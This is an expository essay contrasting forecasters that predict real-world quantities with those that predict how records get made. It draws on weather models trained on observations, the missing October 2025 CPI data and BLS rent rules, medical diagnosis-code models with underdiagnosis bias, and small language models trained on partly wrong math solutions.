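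Boucher and colleagues credit the results near the ground to learning directly from observations there. But a station's reading also depends on where the station stands. If a thermometer is beside a warm wall, a model that has learned this gets a better score without predicting the surrounding air any more accurately. A comparison with station readings can't separate this kind of improvement from better forecasts of the air. Forecasters have corrected model output to match stations for decades, and *WeatherNext 3* cites work on the problem from 1972. Its model has a separate output for stations, which draws on the model's internal state.

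Instrument bias affects the two kinds of model differently. Suppose a satellite channel always reads half a degree too warm. Data assimilation includes bias correction, which should remove most of this error before the analysis reaches an analysis-trained model. An observation-trained model that learns from the raw readings should reproduce the error when it forecasts that channel, and learn to correct for it when it uses the channel to forecast something else.

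GraphDOP's training data were not entirely raw, however. *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) notes that ECMWF had used ERA5 to correct the microwave readings for bias, and that the satellite-derived winds had passed ERA5's quality control. The network had no reanalysis fields as inputs or targets, but the physics-based model still influenced it somewhat through this cleaning. As with the weather records that Durre and colleagues checked, cleaning removes some of the cases on which the two predictors would differ.

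GraphDOP's forecasts do reproduce the effect of viewing angle, which is part of the recording process. When a satellite instrument scans toward the edge of its view, it looks through more air, which changes the reading even if the weather is the same. The ECMWF team set the viewing angle to zero everywhere and took the resulting image as evidence that the network had learned a representation of this effect. An operator can therefore request the same weather at a different viewing angle, which a model that had only memorized typical images could not provide.

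Rare faults would be much harder to find. GraphDOP is trained to minimize squared error, so its best forecast is an average of the possible values, weighted by their probability. If the air is at 24 °C and a temperature logger has a one-in-a-thousand chance of recording 0.0, the best forecast of the logger's entry is 0.999 × 24 + 0.001 × 0, or 23.976 °C, while the forecast of the air temperature is 24 °C. That difference is too small to show whether the model has learned about the fault. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) reports a cold bias of a few tenths of a degree over northern Canada in the version studied, which is about ten times as large and has no known connection to broken loggers.

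### Taking an instrument away

Weather centers test how much an instrument matters by withholding its data and seeing how much the forecasts get worse. McNally and colleagues ran the first such tests on their observation-trained model. They trained it on observations from 2004 to 2021, then made forecasts for June to August 2022 with one group of instruments missing at a time. The groups included the microwave instruments, the infrared instruments and all conventional observations (stations, balloons, aircraft and buoys). They also withheld the same data from the physics-based system.

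Losing data harmed the observation-trained model much more. Withholding microwave readings, for example, had a far larger effect on its four-day temperature forecasts for the northern hemisphere. McNally and colleagues suggest that the model may rely too heavily on these readings and may use the remaining observations less well when some are missing. The physics-based model's equations may also keep its forecasts reasonable when it has less data.

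The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the physics-based system had more instruments to fall back on. It used two infrared sounders of one type with 220 channels each, while the learned model used one with 17 channels. It also had measurements of how the atmosphere bends satellite navigation signals, which the learned model lacked. The tests removed data from the learned model only when it made forecasts, after it had trained with all its instruments. Further training without the missing data might help. The tests are good evidence that this version coped badly with a sudden loss, but they don't show that every observation-trained model would.

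Less extreme evidence comes from a method that estimates each reading's contribution to forecast accuracy without removing any readings. It uses the derivatives of the forecast error with respect to the inputs. Laloyaux and colleagues applied it to temperatures at balloon stations around the Antarctic coast, at a height of about 1.5 km. For forecasts one day ahead, the balloons' temperature readings at that height accounted for about 3% of the reduction in error and one infrared satellite channel for about 2%. For forecasts four days ahead, the balloons' contribution fell to about 0.5% and the satellite channel's rose to about 3%. How much losing a satellite worsens a forecast therefore depends on how far ahead the forecast is.

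In another test, McNally and colleagues trained one version of the model with readings from a microwave sounder on the satellite Metop-A and one version without them. They then compared the two in a period when that instrument supplied no data, and the version trained with its readings still made better forecasts. That version may have learned something about the atmosphere, or something about the sounders of the same type that were still working on other satellites.

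A gap in a model's input doesn't always show why the data is missing. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) simulates the loss of an instrument by setting its encoded input to zero. The model also receives zeros wherever a satellite's path leaves a strip uncovered or a grid cell has no station, so in any one cell, a failed instrument looks the same as one that hasn't passed over. Someone forecasting the weather can treat the two cases alike, but someone forecasting the instrument's next reading can't, because only the working instrument will send one.

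Gaps in the data, and the way they are filled, also affect what a model learns. *FuXiWeather2* (2026) describes a learned assimilation system that gave odd results when its developers withheld data from certain instruments. They attributed this to the system having learned too little from instruments that were often missing in the training data. After they filled the historical gaps with simulated readings, the system used those instruments much more. But the simulated readings were idealized and did not adequately include real observation errors. The system therefore learned from cleaner data than the instruments actually produce, which made them appear more important than they should.

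AIFS avoids much of this because the assimilation system handles a missing instrument before the forecast begins. GraphDOP has no such step. When Boucher and colleagues at ECMWF described GraphDOP's daily near-real-time version in April 2026, they still listed the loss of an instrument among the challenges to solve.

### A month without prices

The US shutdown lasted from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the consumer price index (CPI), had already collected its September data, but it could not carry out the October surveys and did not resume collection until 14 November. According to BLS's *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*, the agency issued no October CPI release, and most of its tables have a dash for the month. It did obtain most of the data that come from sources other than surveys, and it published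 October values for a few indexes that consist entirely of such data.

After the 2025 shutdown, BLS could still collect October payroll numbers from employers, and it published them with the November report. But the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, which BLS could not conduct after the fact. Bloomberg Government's *BLS Cancels October Jobs Report After Missed Data in Shutdown* (2025) reported that there would be no October unemployment rate. People still had jobs or looked for them that month, so a world-modeling predictor can give a rate for October 2025, even though the correct prediction of the official table is a dash.

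BLS did not publish an October 2025 value for the CPI, but it still needed one because the November index builds on the October level. Under its fixed procedure, BLS first estimates a missing price from that month's changes in similar items, which is an attempt to work out what actually happened. If there are no similar items to use, it copies the last price it collected. Copying usually affects few prices, but BLS had collected no survey prices in October, so it copied the last price for all of them.

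For most goods and services, BLS used the September price for October, and the error disappeared a month later. Suppose a loaf of bread cost $2.00 in September, $2.01 in October and $2.02 in November. BLS would enter $2.00 for October and then record the whole 1% rise in November. The monthly changes would be wrong, but the change from September to November would be right.

Rents didn't correct themselves in this way, as Haver Analytics explained. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel every six months. To get one month's change in rents, it takes the sixth root of the panel's change over six months. If R is the average rent in the panel due in November, the calculation is

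November index = October index × (R in November ÷ R in May)^(1/6).

The October panel had last reported in April 2025, so BLS copied its April rents into October. The panel's rents therefore appeared unchanged over six months, and the October index equaled the September index. In November BLS surveyed a different panel and added one month of growth, but it never added October's. The same thing happened to *owners' equivalent rent*, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, which BLS calculates from the same survey.

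BLS did not believe that rents were unchanged in October. Bowman and Brown (2026), writing in BLS's own journal, call that an unlikely economic reality. But a new method would have needed testing and a period for public comment, and BLS feared that a last-minute judgment would look like manipulation. It therefore had good reasons to use a number that was not its best estimate. Anyone who forecast the index from the best available estimate of rents would have been forecasting something other than the index BLS published.

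### What the two forecasters should have predicted

The published annual inflation rate for consumer prices fell from 3.0% in September to 2.7% in November, below all estimates, according to Greenleaf Trust's *November CPI* (2025). The core rate, which leaves out food and energy, fell from 3.0% to 2.6%. econjared's *November CPI comes in a lot cooler* quotes the analyst Omair Sharif, who identified the missing October rents as one reason inflation came in below forecasts.

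A simple calculation shows how far apart a forecaster of prices and a forecaster of the index should have been. Suppose that housing costs rise steadily by 0.3% a month and everything else by 0.2%. Housing makes up about a third of the index, a share that Tipswatch's *What’s inside the foggy November inflation report?* (2025) quotes from Bloomberg. Both forecasters know these figures and differ only in what they are predicting.

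| Change | Forecast of prices | Forecast of the published index |
|---|---|---|
| Housing, September to November 2025 | 0.60% | 0.30% |
| Everything else, September to November 2025 | 0.40% | 0.40% |
| Whole index, September to November 2025 | 0.47% | 0.37% |
| Housing, April 2026 alone | 0.30% | 0.60% |
| Whole index, April 2026 alone | 0.23% | 0.33% |

The lower November forecast contains one month of housing growth instead of two. The April forecasts differ because BLS was then due to survey the October panel again. The last rents it had actually collected from that panel were a year old, but it would still take the sixth root. With steady growth of 0.3% a month, the sixth root of twelve months' growth is

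(1.003¹²)^(1/6) = 1.003² = 1.006,

which is two months' growth in one. A forecaster who knew the rule could have predicted both the shortfall and the month in which it would end.

The tenth of a point in the table is enough to change a rate that BLS publishes to one decimal place, but it accounts for only part of the fall from 3.0% to 2.7%. CEPR, a Washington think tank, pointed to other problems that lowered the measured rate and attributed them to the missing data, not to deliberate manipulation. The late start may have been one of them, since a survey that begins on 14 November could pick up more holiday discounts than usual. Some of the slowdown may also have been real. The forecast miss as a whole is therefore weak evidence that forecasters had predicted prices instead of the index. The rent component is better evidence because the rule's effect on it is known.

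### What the April data corrected

Bowman and Brown recalculated the housing indexes using five other ways to fill in October. One used November's change, another averaged the changes for September and November, and a third used the same panel's average change since 2021. The other two estimated a change for each home from past patterns. The table gives the 12-month increase in owners' equivalent rent under the published method and the three simpler alternatives.

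| Month | Published | November's change | Average of September and November | Panel's past average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.76% | 3.76% | 3.76% | 3.76% |
| November 2025 | 3.35% | 3.71% | 3.63% | 3.79% |
| March 2026 | 3.09% | 3.44% | 3.37% | 3.52% |
| April 2026 | 3.29% | 3.29% | 3.29% | 3.29% |

All the versions converge in April, when actual rents from the missing panel came in. The published index for owners' equivalent rent rose 0.47% that month, after rising 0.24% in March. The index for tenants' rent rose 0.49%, after rising 0.16%.

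The correction also created a false signal. In the published data, the 12-month increase in owners' equivalent rent accelerated from March to April, but it slowed under every alternative that Bowman and Brown tried. Housing inflation was probably easing in April, so the published series would have misled a person or model that relied on it.

The April data established the level of rents but not how much they had changed in October. The panel's tenants paid about 3% more than a year earlier, but that figure doesn't show how much of the increase came in the first six months. If the increase was split evenly between the two halves of the year, October's change would be about 0.24%, close to the two estimates that use neighboring months, 0.24% and 0.26%. The estimate from the panel's history is 0.44%, which would leave almost no increase for the following six months. That is possible, but an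 even split seems more likely to me than a sudden stop.

The low levels from November 2025 to March 2026 remain in the published series. Judging by estimates from neighboring months, the housing level for November 2025 was about 0.3% too low, so the 12-month housing increase BLS reports for November 2026 should be too high by about as much. Forecasters of the index have to account for the gap for more than a year after the surveys resumed.

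### Other rules for the same October

Different users of the CPI filled the October gap in different ways. BLS needed an unbroken series to seasonally adjust its indexes, so it used the geometric mean of the September and November values instead of repeating the September value. For its 2025 annual averages, it left October out and averaged the other eleven months.

The US Treasury needed an October CPI figure because payments on its inflation-protected bonds depend on the index. When a CPI is missing, its rules take the last available 12-month change and spread it evenly over the months. NISA's *TIPS fallback plan for first ever missed CPI report* calculated that this gave a rise of about 0.25% for October. U.S. Treasury's *Treasury uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* announced an official substitute index of 325.604. The Cleveland Fed's *Inflation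 Nowcasting Model* used its own estimates for October. Each of these numbers is a correct prediction of some record, but not a measurement of October's prices.

Prediction markets also had to settle bets on the missing figures. On Polymarket, people could bet on the monthly change in the CPI for November 2025, which BLS did not publish because it had no October index to compare with. Under the market's rules, which Struct's *Will monthly inflation increase by 0.5% or more in November* reproduces, if the figure had not appeared by the next scheduled CPI report, the market would use the most recent earlier month with data. That month was September, when prices rose by 0.3%. A copy of the market's page, *November Inflation*, shows traders giving 0.3% a probability of 99%.

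Knowing every price in the country that November would have given a trader no advantage in this market once the rule applied. The market for October's annual rate ended similarly. Struct's *Will annual inflation increase by 3.0% in October* lists trades at 99.9 cents on the dollar for 3.0%, which was September's rate.

Kalshi, another prediction market, had taken bets on whether prices would rise by more than 0.2% in October 2025. Barchart's *Markets bet on whether CPI will rise more than 0.2% in October* reported odds of 44% at one point, but BLS never published the figure. Kalshi's contracts for November 2026 have a shutdown clause, according to ClearMarket's *CPI month-over-month, November 2026* (2026). It keeps them open until BLS releases the figure or until six months after the shutdown ends, whichever comes first. Such a clause would have kept the October 2025 market open until May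 2026, and there would still have been no figure.

### Fewer inputs or an unfamiliar rule

A weather model that loses a satellite has the same task but less information. Its training data can prepare it for this, because satellites start and stop at different times and leave many gaps in the archive. Its developers can also test it by hiding readings from a working instrument, then using them as an independent check on the forecasts.

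The CPI forecaster had a different problem. BLS had never missed a month before, so practicing on the published series could not have shown what it does when every survey price is missing. Knowing more about rents would not have helped either. The answer was in BLS's documentation of its methods, but a reader still had to realize that the last resort would apply to every rent at once. In *US INFLATION*, MNI was still confirming the details with BLS on 19 December, the day after the release.

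The CPI gap therefore makes it possible to tell the two forecasters apart without knowing what rents did in October 2025. Given only data from before April 2026, a forecaster of rents would predict an ordinary increase for April, while a forecaster of the index would predict about twice the usual increase.

The shutdown also interrupted the October and November 2025 surveys of what households buy, which BLS uses to decide how much each item counts in the CPI. BLS's *2025 Federal Government Shutdown Impact on Consumer Expenditure Surveys* explains that the agency will fill the gap by adjusting the weights of the survey responses it does have. The missing months will affect the index in 2027, so forecasters of the published figure will need to account for this adjustment too.

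## Illnesses that never enter the medical record

Medical records seldom mark their gaps, whereas BLS put a dash in its tables for October 2025, when it collected no prices. A patient with no diabetes code on file may not have diabetes, may not have seen a doctor, or may have a diagnosis on file with another provider. Even when the code is there, its date is the day a doctor diagnosed the disease, not the day it began, as Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) point out in *Biases in electronic health record data*.

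A world-modeling predictor of health would forecast illness, while a record-modeling one would forecast diagnosis codes. Developers have trained several large models on diagnosis codes, and some developers have looked for signs that their model learned how the codes get recorded.

### From a patient's history to dated codes

Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi-2M in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*. They trained it on data from 402,799 participants in UK Biobank, a research cohort of about half a million volunteers. Delphi-2M is a small model, with 2.2 million parameters, based on the language model GPT-2. It takes diagnoses as input instead of word fragments.

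Each diagnosis is a code from the International Classification of Diseases (E11, for example, is type 2 diabetes) paired with the person's age in days when the code first appeared. A second episode of the same illness adds nothing to the history. The model also receives, but does not predict, the person's sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. Young people can go decades without a diagnosis, so the developers scattered "no event" markers through each history, about one every five years. These markers let the model update its forecast as the person ages.

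From a partial history, Delphi-2M calculates a rate λ for each of more than 1,000 diagnosis codes and for death. It treats them as competing to happen first:

P(next code is j) = λⱼ ÷ Σᵢ λᵢ, and the average wait for the next code is 1 ÷ Σᵢ λᵢ.

Suppose a person's yearly rate is 0.02 for a diabetes code and 0.08 for all other codes combined. The average wait for the next code is then 10 years, and that code has a 20% chance of being diabetes. The chance of a diabetes code within a year is 1 − e^(−0.02), or about 2%. The training loss is the sum of two log losses, one for which code came next and one for how long it took. Both depend only on what is in the record, so training treats a participant with undiagnosed diabetes as someone who is still waiting for the code.

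Delphi-2M predicts codes about as well as established risk scores for cardiovascular disease and dementia. On participants it had not seen, it scored an average of 0.76 on the ranking measure that Roger and colleagues used for tampering, where guessing gives 0.5. The score was 0.70 for predictions made ten years ahead.

### Source, recruitment and country

UK Biobank assembled its diagnoses from participants' own reports, general practices, hospitals, and cancer and death registers, but not every source covers every participant. *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay* (Young, McGovern and colleagues, 2022) reports that linked general practice records exist for only about 45% of the cohort. When a participant has no records from a source, any diagnosis that only that source would have supplied is missing too.

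Delphi-2M learned this pattern. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicts rates that are on average ten times higher for people who already have some other hospital record. Hospitals make 93% of diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, and the model predicts it at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital data. Part of this difference is real, because people who have been in hospital tend to be sicker, but Shmatko and colleagues conclude that some of it is an artefact of incomplete data. A file that received no hospital data is unlikely to contain a septicaemia code, however ill the person was, so a low predicted rate is right for the file but may underestimate the person's risk of illness.

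Recruitment had a similar effect. Most participants joined between the ages of 40 and 70, and they had to be alive to join, so the data contain no deaths before recruitment. A model predicting these records should therefore give a 35-year-old participant almost no chance of dying, although some people do die at that age. UK Biobank also asked about smoking and drinking at recruitment, just when deaths start to appear in the data. A model could therefore have learned that answering a question about smoking raises the risk of death. To prevent this, the developers randomly moved the dates of those answers up to 20 years earlier or 40 years later. They think this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking and drinking in the model.

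The volunteers are also wealthier, better educated and more often white British than the general population. National death rates can correct the model's estimates of mortality, but they don't show how often people who never volunteer get asthma.

Shmatko and colleagues then tested the model on the records of 1.93 million people in Denmark without retraining it. Its average score was 0.67, against 0.69 in the matching UK test, and it mostly predicted the same diseases well in both countries. They take this as a sign that many of the learned patterns reflect how diseases really develop. That is reasonable, since patterns that came from quirks of UK Biobank's data collection would not help the model predict disease in Denmark.

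However, the score measures only how well the model ranks people. If Danish doctors diagnosed half as many cases of some disease, with the missed cases spread evenly, the ranking could stay the same while every predicted rate was double the recorded rate. The Danish diagnoses also come from a register of hospital admissions, so neither test includes a disease that doctors in both countries tend to miss.

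### A model that also predicts the visits

A much larger model from the same year includes the recording process in its forecast. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) presents Comet, a family of models trained on 115 billion medical events from 118 million patients. Comet predicts visits, test results and prescriptions as well as diagnoses. It forecasts an event by simulating a patient's future record many times and counting how often the event occurs. Its probabilities are well calibrated for the number of office visits, emergency visits and hospital admissions in the next year.

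The records come from 310 health systems, and Comet's developers warn that patients may also receive care elsewhere. They explain that Comet's tokens for the passage of time let it read and generate patterns of absent data. Comet can therefore simulate a two-year gap in a patient's record, but the simulation doesn't show whether the patient was well or was seeing a doctor elsewhere.

Waxler and colleagues took patients who eventually received one of nine rheumatic diagnoses and used Comet to generate forecasts from the year before that diagnosis. Whatever the eventual diagnosis, the largest model gave most patients at least a 10% risk of osteoarthritis at some point. The developers think this is partly because osteoarthritis is common, and partly because doctors' early diagnoses are often wrong or imprecise. If a doctor is likely to record osteoarthritis before finding the real cause, a model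 that predicts codes well should predict the osteoarthritis code, even though the diagnosis is wrong.

Comet also flagged many diseases weeks before the diagnosis. The study does not establish whether it detected the disease early or picked up signs in the record that a doctor was already looking for it. Either would improve the score, but only early detection would help a doctor who suspects nothing. *EHR2Path* (2025) explains that its model predicts a patient's next recorded state, so an output with few entries means that the hospital will probably record little, not that little is wrong with the patient.

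### What a missing test says about a patient

Statisticians classify missing values by why they are missing. A value is *missing at random* if, among patients with the same recorded information, the chance that it is missing does not depend on the value itself. For example, if a clinic tests the blood sugar of everyone over 50 and nobody else, the younger patients' results are missing at random, because whether a patient is tested depends only on age, which is on file. A value is *missing not at random* if the chance that it is missing depends on the value even among patients with the same recorded information. This happens when a doctor orders the test only for patients who look unwell and doesn't write down how they look. The patients without a result then have lower blood sugar, on average, than tested patients whose files are otherwise identical.

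Recorded data usually can't show which kind of gap they contain, because telling the kinds apart would require the missing values. They can show that whether a value is missing helps to predict something else. *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026) studied 297,861 participants in All of Us, a US research program, of whom 11.1% went on to develop functional impairment. Results for albumin, a blood protein, were missing for 32.1% of those who became impaired and 51.4% of the others. By Bayes' rule, about 15% of people with an albumin result became impaired, compared with about 7% of people without one.

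Agniel and colleagues examined this effect for 272 kinds of laboratory test. They used the records of all 669,452 patients whom two Boston hospitals treated in one year, 2005–06, except those over 89 or of unknown age or sex. They checked whether each record showed the patient as alive three years after that year ended. After adjustment for age, sex and race, the mere presence of a test order was associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests. Patients with the order were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22. The 22 include cholesterol tests, which doctors tend to order at routine checkups.

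The researchers then compared two sets of predictors of survival. The first was the test's result and whether the laboratory had flagged it as high or low. The second was the hour and weekday of the order and the time since the previous test of the same kind. They could build these models for 210 tests, and for 174 of them at least one set improved on predictions from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the results did for 118 of those 174 tests (68%).

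The white blood cell count, a common sign of infection, shows why.

| When the doctor ordered the test | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---|
| 4 a.m. | Normal | 85.4% |
| 4 p.m. | Low | 93.0% |
| 4 p.m. | High | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last one | Normal | 78.9% |
| At least a year after the last one | Low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last one | High | 95.3% |

Doctors rarely order a blood count at 4 a.m. unless they are worried about a patient, so the time of the order partly reflects that worry. Agniel and colleagues found that whether the patient was staying in the hospital explained some but not all of the pattern by hour. They deliberately used simple models, so the study does not show that timing would still matter more than results in a model that also included the patient's diseases and medicines. Some blood values also vary naturally over the day.

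Both kinds of predictor should use the timing of a test, since it is evidence about the patient's health as well as about the hospital. But they would respond differently to a change in hospital routine. If the hospital began testing every inpatient at 4 a.m., a world-modeling predictor that knew of the change would stop treating the hour as a bad sign, while a model that had only learned the old association would forecast many more deaths. Researchers have made a similar mistake. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* describes a daily rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels that researchers first attributed to the body clock and later traced, at least in part, to more frequent sampling of sicker patients.

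Excluding patients with sparse records makes gaps less common, but it may also select for sicker patients. Comet's developers trained and tested the model this way, using only patients with enough recorded care. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) found that among 10,000 patients who received anesthesia, those in the fourth class of a standard health scale had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in the first, healthiest class.

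### Equal illness, unequal diagnosis

The gap between illness and diagnosis codes does the most harm when it is wider for some groups than for others. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 100 develop a disease over five years. Doctors test group A often and diagnose 90 of its cases, but they test group B less and diagnose only 45. They never diagnose the disease in someone who doesn't have it.

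| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| World-modeling forecast: develops the disease | 10% | 10% |
| Record-modeling forecast: receives a code | 9% | 4.5% |
| Chance that a person without a code has the disease | 10 of 910, or 1.1% | 55 of 955, or 5.8% |

A health service that used the record-modeling forecast in the second row to decide whom to screen would start with group A, although group B has more than five times as many undiagnosed cases. This would widen the difference that produced the forecast.

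Training on codes strongly favors this forecast. In group B, its log loss is lower than the world-modeling predictor's by an average of 0.02 nats per person. That is more than three times its lead for the temperature logger, whose faults were much rarer. The codes alone don't reveal the problem, because group B's file looks the same as that of a group in which 45 people fell ill and doctors found every case.

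Benitez-Aurioles, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting heterogeneous diagnostic bias when developing clinical prediction models*, agree that the problem cannot be solved with only the usual predictors and the diagnoses. They add negative test results and how advanced the disease was at diagnosis. If doctors seldom test a group, it will have few negative results and many late diagnoses. They fit a hidden Markov model in which patients move from no disease to an early and then a late stage, and the chance of a test depends on the stage and the patient's characteristics.

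A study of chronic kidney disease in 123,460 UK Biobank participants found that diabetes multiplied the odds of a urine test in any six months by about 10. Patients without kidney disease or in its early stage had a 2.5% chance of a test per half-year on average, compared with 58% in the late stage. Doctors therefore find some of the kidney disease in people with diabetes because they test them more often. In an ordinary prediction model, diabetes roughly doubled the odds of a kidney diagnosis, but after correction for differences in testing, it raised them by about half.

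Among people without diabetes, there were 1.55 cases for every one the ordinary model predicted. Leaving sex, ethnicity and deprivation out of the model did not change this ratio. The corrected model brought it to 1.01, but this is limited evidence for the correction, because the hidden Markov model had itself filled in the missing cases that both models were tested on. Simulations provide better evidence, because the researchers knew who was ill. In the simulations, the correction improved the ratio for the underdiagnosed group from 1.34 to 1.01. When the simulated tests missed 5–10% of cases, contrary to the model's assumptions, the ratio improved only to 1.20.

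The corrected forecast still gives only the chance that a patient would be diagnosed if doctors tested everyone as often as they test a well-monitored group. It approximates the chance of illness only to the extent that doctors find all the cases in that group.

### Checks outside the diagnosis codes

Death registers offer an independent check on whether and when patients died. *An evaluation of the impact of missing deaths on overall survival analyses* compared the records of US lung cancer patients with a national index of deaths. Among patients whose deaths were missing from the medical records, 39% had their last recorded activity within a month of dying and 74% within four months. When a patient's records stop, the patient may therefore have died, so these gaps are not random. In a simulated dataset that captured only 63.4% of deaths, the estimate of median survival for one group of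 patients was 3.3 months too long. Registers can't establish which undiagnosed diseases a person had, and the cause of death, like a diagnosis, depends on what a doctor writes down.

Reviewing full patient files can catch errors in coding. *Validating Type 2 Diabetes Diagnoses Across the Madrid Hospital Network* found that 94% of hospital admissions with a type 2 diabetes code met the criteria for the disease, but about one in five admissions that met the criteria lacked the code. Reviewers can find an uncoded case only if the file contains evidence of the disease, so they will miss a patient who was never tested.

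UK Biobank avoided that limit for diabetes by screening all its participants. At enrolment it measured HbA1c, a marker of average blood sugar over recent months, and did not send the results to participants or their doctors, so the results did not influence who got a diagnosis. Among 166,846 participants with general practice records and no diabetes diagnosis, Young and colleagues found 1,703 with a result in the diabetic range. Of these 1,703, 87.7% later received a diagnosis, and the median time to diagnosis for the whole group was 2.2 years. During that wait, a world-modeling predictor should report diabetes, while a record-modeling predictor should report that a diagnosis code will probably be recorded in the next few years.

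The number of later diagnoses found depends on which records are searched. Chen, Cheuk and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns of Delayed Diagnosis of Hypertension and Diabetes*, also used UK Biobank and found 9,909 people with abnormal blood markers and no diabetes diagnosis. Only 4,603 of them (46%) had received one by the end of follow-up. The two studies defined an abnormal result somewhat differently, but much of the difference in their findings is probably because Young and colleagues required linked general practice records and also counted a diabetic-range laboratory result in them as a diagnosis. Linking more records can reveal a diagnosis that is missing from one source, but it can't show that people with no recorded diagnosis didn't have the illness.

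The blood test also has errors. UK Biobank's HbA1c values are lower than those from general practice, and without a correction the count of undiagnosed cases falls from 1,703 to 1,076. Screening alone also can't show whether doctors miss a larger share of cases in one group than in another. *Ethnic differences in prevalence of actionable HbA1c levels in UK Biobank* reports undiagnosed diabetes in 3.6% of South Asian and 3.0% of Black participants, against 0.8% overall. The higher figures could reflect more missed diagnoses, more diabetes, or both, and telling which requires the number of diagnosed cases in each group.

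Shmatko and colleagues compared Delphi-2M with HbA1c, a single blood test, and found that the test predicted diabetes codes better. HbA1c could also serve as the outcome instead of the codes. Researchers could then check whether Delphi-2M's rates follow the blood results or the diagnoses in groups whose diabetes goes undiagnosed for different lengths of time. For example, Young and colleagues found that people without obesity waited longer for a diagnosis than people with obesity at the same HbA1c level.

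## Wrong answers mixed into training text

Training text often contains different answers to the same question, because people disagree and web crawlers collect all their answers. A world-modeling predictor would give the correct answer, while a record-modeling predictor would give each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers in the text.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems to see what training favors. Each main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Every problem appears once with a correct worked solution and once with a corrupted one.

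For example, one problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution expands the bracket to 6x + 15 and ends with 2x + 15. For a *random* error, the program that writes the corpus puts a plausible mistake into one step, so the answer might be 2x + 11. For a *coherent* error, the program applies the same wrong rule to every problem of that type. If the rule is a(b + c) = ab + c, the bracket becomes 6x + 5 and the answer is 2x + 5.

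Correct and corrupted solutions have the same format and are equally common. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would therefore give the correct solution a probability of 0.500, whichever kind of error the corpus contained. A world-modeling predictor would give the correct solution a probability close to 1.

### Counting all the wrong answers

Earlier versions of the paper measured *pair accuracy*, which is how often the model gave the correct solution a higher probability than one corrupted solution. With random errors, pair accuracy rose from 65% for a model with 3.5 million parameters to 85% for one with 86 million. A model that only copied frequencies would score even higher, so these scores don't show a strong preference for the truth.

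Suppose a problem has eight equally common wrong answers. The frequency-copying model gives the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 6.25%. Pair accuracy would be 100% because the correct answer is more probable than any single wrong one, although the wrong answers together are as probable as the correct one.

Krestnikov fixed this by listing every wrong answer that the program could have written for a problem and adding up their probabilities. The new score is

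share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all listed wrong answers).

This share is 50.0% for the frequency-copying model, however many wrong answers there are. In a rerun with random errors, the 86-million-parameter models had a pair accuracy of 87.4% but a share of 59.0%. Most of their apparent preference for truth came from the wrong answers being split among different alternatives. In a second corpus, each problem appears only once, with either a correct or a corrupted solution, and the share was almost the same, at 59.4%.

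Smaller models scored below 50% on the main corpus, with 18.6% at 3.5 million parameters and 44.1% at 26 million. A model that can't do the mathematics spreads its probability over many strings, and most of the listed strings are wrong, so a low score doesn't mean that the model favored wrong answers. In a control whose training data had no errors, a perfect model would score 100%, but a 3.5-million-parameter model scored 64% and an 86-million-parameter model scored 99.7%.

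Krestnikov also trained models on 500,000 texts and tested them on about 2,500 new problems. The table shows the share of probability on the correct answer when the correct and wrong answers have the same length.

| Parameters | Random errors | One coherent wrong rule | No errors in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 15.1% | 49.4% | not tested |
| 86 million | 45.5% | 52.4% | 91.0% |
| 202 million | 48.5% | 51.9% | 92.2% |
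| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 97.9% |
| 474 million | 54.9% | 49.9% | 97.2% |

When the wrong answers follow a coherent rule, the share stays within about 2.5 points of 50% at every model size. When the errors are random, it clearly exceeds 50% only in the two largest models. Those two also have a newer architecture, and a model of about the same size with the older architecture averaged 51.2% over two training runs (50.1% and 52.3%). The improvement may depend on architecture as well as size.

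How common the errors are relative to correct solutions also matters. When 80% of solutions followed the coherent wrong rule, small models gave the wrong answer more probability than the correct one in 90% of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Random errors had less influence. With four randomly corrupted solutions for every correct one, a model that copied the training frequencies would give the correct answer a 20% share, but the 86-million-parameter models gave it 36%.

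### The compression argument

Krestnikov designed the experiments around an argument about compression. A model's log loss on a text, measured in bits, is the length of the code needed to store that text using the model's probabilities. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it further.

A model that has stored the rules of algebra can work out any correct answer from them, but it can't work out random errors, which follow no rule. If eight wrong answers are equally likely, specifying which one appears in the text takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits, so 5,000 such problems take 15,000 bits. Coherent errors take far fewer, because the model stores the false rule a(b + c) = ab + c once and works out every wrong answer from it.

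The model must also store whether each solution is correct or corrupted, which nothing in the problem predicts. The total length is

L = L(correct rules) + L(wrong rules) + L(which solutions are corrupted) + L(answers, given all of that).

Unlike coherent errors, random errors make the last term large. A model with limited capacity might therefore learn the correct rules well but random errors badly, and favor correct answers. This advantage disappears if the errors follow a rule as short as the correct one.

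However, the argument does not imply that an ideal predictor would favor the truth. No predictor can avoid the 3 bits for a random error, even by giving the correct answer more than half the probability. Giving it 59% on every problem instead of 50% would raise the log loss by about 0.024 bits per answer. The extra 9 points must therefore come from the limits of the model or its training.

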